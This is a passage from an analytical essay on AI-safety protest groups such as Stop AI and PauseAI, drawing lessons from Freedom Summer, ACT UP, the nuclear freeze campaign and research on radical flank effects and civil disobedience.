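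Martin Newell, later a member of Christian Climate Action, and Susan van der Hijden damaged a lorry in 2000. They had hoped to act with members of Trident Ploughshares, but the partnership broke down because one member did not want to be responsible for Newell's suffering in jail. Newell and van der Hijden were prepared for five or ten years in prison, while the others thought three months was a lot. Van der Hijden believed that being Catholic made the two of them "more accepting of sacrifices". This is one person's explanation, but it resembles Sosis's idea that belief makes a sacrifice feel smaller.

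### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, a project known as Freedom Summer brought hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi, where civil rights organisations had them register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The murder of James Chaney and two colleagues in June showed how dangerous this was. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the project's application forms and used them to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but did not go.

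Applicants in both groups had written eloquently about why they supported the project, so the strength of their stated convictions did not explain who went. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more and closer ties to other volunteers. McAdam traced these ties through the application form, which asked for the names of people to keep informed about the applicant's summer. Friends and past activism helped people follow through on a project that their shared values had made them willing to join.

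McAdam's study of Freedom Summer applicants includes people who withdrew, which gives it an advantage over interviews with veteran activists. For *Persistent Pacifism*, Wehr and Downton (1998) interviewed thirty long-serving peace activists to develop a theory of how commitment lasts, but people who had given up might have described the same beliefs and friendships. McAdam's study provides less evidence about endurance, because going to Mississippi once is not the same as continuing for years, and everyone in the sample had already cared enough to apply.

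Nepstad and Christian Smith tested McAdam's explanation on Americans who joined work brigades in Nicaragua during its civil war in the 1980s. In *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism*, they confirm the importance of personal ties but question whether volunteers' freedom from jobs and families mattered much. In a later analysis, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen argued that a friendship is most likely to draw someone into activism when it supports an identity she already values. Being a Christian, a socialist or a teacher can be such an identity.

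A church can supply everything that distinguished the people who went to Mississippi. It is an organisation, it often gives members their first experience of campaigning, and it introduces them to others who may go too. If a survey found more believers among committed activists, friendship might therefore explain the result. The kibbutz experiment supports this, because cooperation there depended on who prayed together. An atheist group that meets every week and trains its members in pairs or small groups could reasonably expect many of the same benefits.

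The case that belief itself sustains people is strongest where they must sacrifice a lot and are unlikely to succeed. Strict rules helped only the religious communes, and the activists who expected to spend years in prison were mostly people who left the outcome to God. An unbeliever can also think an act is right whatever its outcome. The sociologist David Meyer, praising Nepstad's book, wrote that "even the faith of atheists" can keep people going (*Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*). But a secular group has to persuade its members that an act can be right even if it fails, whereas a Christian group can draw on a doctrine of witness that its members have heard since childhood.

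Activists who give up do not always lack commitment. Leander thought most Swedish activists would consider doing something else if they saw their actions were changing nothing. The American Plowshares movement lasted far longer than the Swedish one, but the United States kept its nuclear weapons.

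## What AI protest groups could borrow and what they lack

Stop AI and PauseAI both take much of their moral authority from AI researchers' warnings, but neither has much of what held earlier movements together.

| Movement | Moral authority | Rituals | Solidarity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular Gandhian groups (Committee of 100, Clamshell Alliance) | Danger of nuclear war or accidents; willingness to go to jail | Mass sit-downs and occupations | Individual pledges; later, affinity groups | Hope of larger crowds; friendships made in detention |
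| ACT UP | Illness; self-taught expertise | Weekly meetings, political funerals | Care for the sick and for those arrested | Members' own lives at stake; early victories |
| Extinction Rebellion | Climate science; respectable defendants | Mock funerals, die-ins, grief circles | Local groups, wellbeing teams | Mutual care; refusal to be complicit |
| Stop AI | AI experts' warnings; willingness to go to jail | Monthly protests, one vigil | A few friends, some of whom shared a house | Belief that little time remains |
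| PauseAI | AI experts' warnings; lawful conduct | Marches, placard-making | Local groups, training conferences | Growing crowds; some access to politicians |

### Practices worth copying

Affinity groups may be the easiest practice to copy, because a dozen people can form one without asking anyone's permission. Members need a few evenings of training, which activists from other campaigns already know how to give. *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026) reports that in November 2026 about a dozen people from two climate groups and a New York community organisation occupied the lobby of Anthropic's New York office while another dozen or two protested outside.

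Stop AI has perhaps enough active members for only two or three affinity groups, so a quarrel in one could split the whole organisation. The Clamshell Alliance had scores of these groups and could survive a quarrel inside one of them.

A group that adopts a nonviolence pledge also has to decide beforehand what happens when somebody breaks it. Someone must hear the complaint, have the power to suspend a member and know when to call the police. Stop AI had to work this out quickly when Sam Kirchner allegedly attacked its leader. Members should also agree on whether damaging property counts as violence, because somebody will eventually propose cutting the power to a data centre. The Clamshell Alliance was divided over whether cutting a fence was violent.

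The rules need to cover speech as well. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, hired the campaigner John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut AI down, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

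Pledges bind only those who sign them. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, visited two groups' online forums but had no role in either group. Expulsion can also cut a desperate person off from the last friends who might talk him out of violence. A group could ask one member to stay in touch with anyone it expels, if that is safe.

To care for distressed members, a group needs people who can recognise a crisis, money for professional help and, ideally, members' friends who do not share the expectation of catastrophe. An outside authority can also make it easier for members to stop a protest. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Michaël Trazzi ended his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. He told supporters that the movement would continue, so he could stop without admitting defeat. Groups that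 support a fast could have a doctor set limits before it begins. They could not force a striker to respect those limits, but they could refuse to publicise the fast once the striker exceeded them.

Defendants need lawyers, money to replace lost wages, and people to accompany them in court, often for a long time. Wynd Kaufmyn waited sixteen months after her arrest for her trial. PauseAI could hardly pay for such help without weakening its promise to stay within the law, so a separate fund would have to do it. A fund could not remove the risk for the many AI workers in California who are on visas, since they could lose the right to stay in the United States if convicted, but they could still help by driving people home from jail.

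ACT UP won early access to drugs because its members had learned enough to design a workable policy and officials had the power to adopt it. The AI groups already have experts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke at the protest outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, according to KQED. The groups have more trouble finding a demand that a particular official could grant soon. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would be much easier to win than a worldwide ban, but it might leave the danger almost unchanged. The groups could also lose their experts, as ACT UP did when its treatment experts became able to negotiate without it.

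Public rituals need repetition and a form that strangers can understand. Elliot Callender's table of empty plates on Thanksgiving was easy to understand, and Stop AI could add repetition by holding its lantern vigil every month. A mock funeral for humanity would be riskier, because the coffin would be empty and bystanders who think extinction is far-fetched might laugh. ACT UP's mourners carried people they had known, many of whom had asked for such a funeral. If AI activists instead named people whose deaths their families blame on chatbots, they would need those families' consent.

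Protest groups can make room for religious members mostly by letting them pray at protests and explain themselves in religious terms in court, without asking anyone else to join in. Extinction Rebellion showed that this can work. AI groups may find it harder to agree with believers about the future. Some of their activists hope that technology will extend human life or improve human thinking, a hope many religious people would distrust. A bishop might also condemn autonomous weapons but see no reason to stop all AI research.

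### What the AI groups lack

AI protest groups most obviously lack people whom the danger has visibly harmed. Nobody has yet died from the superintelligence that Stop AI fears. An experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that this makes recruitment harder. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories made readers more concerned, but those with identifiable victims raised concern significantly more than those that relied on statistics.

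In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, ran a randomised trial to test which dangers make people willing to act. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that environmental damage scored highest, at 100, while job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction, the lowest, 14. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) reports similar results from an earlier test with 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

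These results are good evidence about how to get signatures but weaker evidence about who will go to jail, because signing a petition takes seconds. Stop AI needs only a few people who care enormously, and the members who have blocked doors so far were mostly afraid of extinction. A group that changed its message to attract the public might lose those members.

The AI groups also lack a shared past. ACT UP could draw on friendships, newspapers and bars that gay people had built up over decades. Some AI activists know one another from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A narrow shared past can also put off outsiders. At the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026, Transformer reported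 a crowd of mostly men, nearly all of them white, some with signs that only people familiar with AI would understand.

Turnout at AI protests remains small even when large organisations are involved. An organisation can endorse a walkout much more easily than it can persuade its members to leave work. Irreplaceable, a campaign founded in 2026 by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organised a walkout across 50 American cities on Tuesday 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United and Women's March. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

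ACT UP kept its members involved partly by winning. Stop AI demands a permanent worldwide ban, which makes it hard to count anything else as a victory. Local opponents of data centres have had many more successes. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres by spring 2026. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Most of the opponents were worried about water, electricity bills and noise. They may have slowed AI a little as a side effect, though a company that loses one site can often build on another.

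The forum essay compares the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, who gave up a Saturday rather than just signing a petition. The townspeople also had the advantage of asking a local authority to refuse one building.

AI protest groups struggle to aim their protests at the thing they fear. Blocking an AI company's office does not stop its models, which run on computers elsewhere, and the staff can work from home. Even if a blockade closed the company for a month, its rivals would continue. Blockading a data centre under construction would be more closely connected to the danger, but a handful of people could not keep it up for long. The weak connection between protest and danger makes a necessity defence difficult to argue in court, and makes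 it harder for activists to tell whether they are achieving anything.

### Former staff, workers and bereaved families

Former AI lab employees can supply some of the missing authority. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic and joined the November protest there, resembles ACT UP's experts more than its patients, because the danger he is protesting has not yet harmed him.

People who still work at AI companies have more power than those who leave. Gene Sharp argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of others, and AI companies depend heavily on their researchers. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 essay by a member of Social Change Lab, cites the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare. Google withdrew from the programme. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy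 concerned*, a LessWrong commenter argued for fasting outside Anthropic rather than OpenAI because many Anthropic employees care about safety, and seeing a hunger striker at the entrance might start arguments inside the company. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that the fasts changed any decision at Anthropic.

Workers whose jobs are at risk have taken part in protests. One of the picture-book authors and illustrators at the London march in February 2026 told Transformer that AI was copying their work and replacing them. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won contract terms that limit its use. They could pressure the studios directly because the studios needed them. An illustrator whose clients have already switched to AI doesn't have that power, but she can tell a court or a journalist how AI has affected her.

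Bereaved families might have the greatest authority. So far they have mostly gone to court, for example over teenagers' deaths that they blame on the chatbot company Character.AI, and there is no well-documented case of such a family joining a blockade against AI. The forum essay offers as a model the father of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful material on Instagram. He campaigned lawfully, about a product already on the market, and helped bring about the Online Safety Act. Families like his can say a great deal about how companies design chatbots, but their loss is not evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone.

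Accounts of real victims can also overstate what their cases achieved. In January 2020, police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a facial recognition error. The Waging Nonviolence essay credits activists who rallied around his case with forcing San Francisco and other cities to ban the technology. San Francisco had already passed its ban in 2019, though his case did help later campaigns.

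### Proposals for a mass movement

In December 2026, Brandon Pho, a reporter for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, asked whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures, and described a gap between its urgency and its openness to them. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a forum post that cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, had made the same complaint earlier and recommended tactics from the British climate movement to people who said they expected everyone to die.

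People who warn of an AI catastrophe but do not join protests may still believe their own warnings. They disagree with the protesters largely about what would help. A tactic can fail however urgent the problem is, and someone who expects a catastrophe has good reason to avoid protests that would make it more likely.

The Waging Nonviolence essay argued that a movement needs grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political system open to change. When it appeared, AI campaigners were short of nearly all of these. It argued that people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. By late 2026 there were many more grievances, and Coxon's resignation had served as a trigger, at least in Britain. The movement still had no leader with a following close to Martin Luther King's or Greta Thunberg's.

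Cathy Rogers, a consultant for Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from using a variety of tactics toward one goal. Some activists changed how the public thought, others bought shares to influence companies, and others worked on elections. She suggested that AI groups meet regularly to look for a common aim, though she wondered whether they would find one.

Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, wants the movement to begin with people whom AI is already hurting because, he told Transformer, they are "the people that are going to fight the hardest". He expects protests about jobs, surveillance and children to attract crowds that talk of extinction never will. The forum essay makes a similar case, in the hope that people who first worry about a child's chatbot will later worry about AI more generally. Campaigners who care most about extinction need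 not fear that other people's worries will compete with theirs. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people, in which reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments did not test whether concern about present harms leads people to worry about extinction.

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, thinks the project is a mistake. He told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects it to demand measures that attract supporters but make poor policy, such as bans on new data centres. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, similarly fears that an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate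 people" with a poor understanding of the problem, citing the dispute over how much water data centres use.

McCoy answers that Congress will pass some law on AI anyway, and the people who have organised will shape it. Supporters of a mass movement also point to SB 1047, a fairly modest California AI safety bill. Several AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. If moderate proposals fail too, campaigners may lose little by asking for more. But one veto is weak evidence, and a failed mass movement could make politicians less willing to listen the next time.

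In *Freeze AI!* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely recommends copying the nuclear freeze campaign. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She avoided technical arguments about particular missiles, so anyone could understand what she wanted. Activists first put the idea on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, where it won 59 per cent of the vote. Later votes covered about a third of the American electorate, and the proposal passed almost everywhere. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park.

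The freeze campaign solved several problems that the AI groups face. Each local vote was a victory, so supporters could win something without waiting for a superpower treaty. The campaign did not need visible victims either, although the survivors of Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do. But it relied heavily on churches. Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar, who considered religious groups its most important supporters and called the American Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, and historians still argue about how much the campaign influenced the arms treaties that followed. The campaign was also overwhelmingly lawful, so its history supports PauseAI's approach more than Stop AI's.

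### Whom a hunger strike persuades

When Guido Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic in 2025, some of the harshest criticism came from people who shared his fears. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or attracting public attention, and that this one could not coerce Anthropic. The commenter thought it would get attention only from "people who are already amenable" within effective altruism and rationalism, and might encourage some of them to harm themselves in the same way.

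A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 per cent confident that they work. The commenter thought effective altruists dismissed protest too quickly, but was unsure whether the evidence applied to hunger strikes.

The critic was partly wrong about attention. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, according to UnHerd, and their readers are not mainly effective altruists. Nobody has measured whether those readers changed their minds. The worry about imitation has more support, since other activists soon began fasts in Britain and India, and Callender followed a year later. Trazzi told Transformer that Gandhi had inspired him and that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him because it was easy to ignore.

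### Do disruptive groups help moderate ones?

Even if most people dislike Stop AI, it might help PauseAI. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when an extreme group changes how the public sees a moderate one. The effect can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the extremists discredit the moderates too. Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that radical action benefited the moderates, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) explains. But the moderate groups may have been growing for other reasons, which a record of donations cannot rule out.

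Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant first read about an activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, then about a moderate group whose description was always the same. In the climate experiment, some people read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

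Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.15 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69.31 among the others, a small difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Those who had read about the stone-throwers were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend an event. The increase in support came from the other group's radical tactics, and radical aims had no effect. The group that used radical tactics lost a lot of support, but support for climate policy did not fall.

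Simpson and colleagues point out that their method may favour a positive result because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. In real life, opponents can also persuade the public that the groups are the same. This is a serious problem for PauseAI, because reporters asked about both groups after the attack on Altman's home.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory, using surveys from just before and just after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent of the British public, according to the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest. The survey had no comparison group of people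 who had not been exposed to the protests, so other climate news at the time could account for part of the rise. One of the researchers, Rogers, was from Social Change Lab, which advises movements, but that affiliation does not make the figures wrong.

Other studies have had different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested people's reactions to activists who blocked an office building, obstructed public transport or damaged infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about these acts were less willing to support the activists, join the climate movement or back policies such as a carbon tax. Support fell further when the acts were more extreme, and the moderate group gained no support. Nylund and colleagues studied 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. They also found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists,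 but found no loss of support for the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

Most of the studies agree that disruptive activists make themselves unpopular, but they disagree about whether disruption helps or hurts anyone else. Any benefit seems small. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were very unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress. The best Stop AI can hope for may be a similar result, in which its members go to jail and PauseAI, which expelled Stop AI's founders, becomes the group politicians prefer to talk to.

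Climate Matters' *Study of the month* concludes that when a protest seems legitimate, people are more likely to discuss the issue itself than the conflict around it. Researchers have not yet repeated these experiments with AI groups. Climate activists can assume that nearly everyone has heard of climate change, but many people who read about a blockade at OpenAI may be learning for the first time that anyone fears AI could cause human extinction.

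### The case against breaking the law over AI

Some people oppose civil disobedience over AI risk because experts disagree about the danger. John Rawls wanted lawbreakers to protest only clear wrongs, and human extinction by AI is not clear in his sense. A protester who blocks a door over a forecast claims the right to act on her own estimate of a probability. If she may do so, so may someone who blocks a regulator's door because he thinks delaying AI will cause deaths by delaying new medicines.

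Activists can reply that the companies share their fear. Pho reported that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, it warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning shows that the fear is not a fringe one, but it does not show how likely Anthropic's executives think a catastrophe is, because companies list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. A risk can also be serious enough to justify precautions while experts still dispute its size. That argument supports regulation more strongly than it supports trespass, because legislators, unlike a protester, can weigh the risk against the benefits.

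Another objection is that lawful routes remain open, since a cause with broad public support can try to win elections first. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

The same survey can support the opposite conclusion. If most voters want rules and Congress has not passed them, the political process may be faulty, and democratic theorists defend civil disobedience as a response to such faults. According to the forum essay, the British government held over 530 ministerial-level meetings with AI companies and their allies, who outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. The essay also cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that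 average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics of that study point out that average and rich Americans usually want the same thing, so average citizens often get their way anyway.

This reply works better for some demands than for others. Someone who broke the law to obtain mandatory safety standards could say she was acting for a majority that politicians had ignored. Stop AI cannot say that about a permanent worldwide ban, because voters who want an off switch for AI evidently expect it to be in use.

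The most serious objection is that imitators could turn violent. Within two days of the firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026, police arrested two more people for shooting at the house, though they reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama. Transformer found people on social media joking about the firebombing and asking how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Activists who break the law openly and wait for the police are doing something very different, but they also tell the public that the emergency is too urgent for ordinary rules, and they cannot choose who hears that message. PauseAI avoids this problem by refusing to break any law, which gives its volunteers a simple rule that they do not have to reconsider under pressure.

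According to Transformer's article, decades of warnings about climate change have not led to many attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate activists have believed that everyone would be dead within two years, and people who expect disaster over several decades have more time to be patient.
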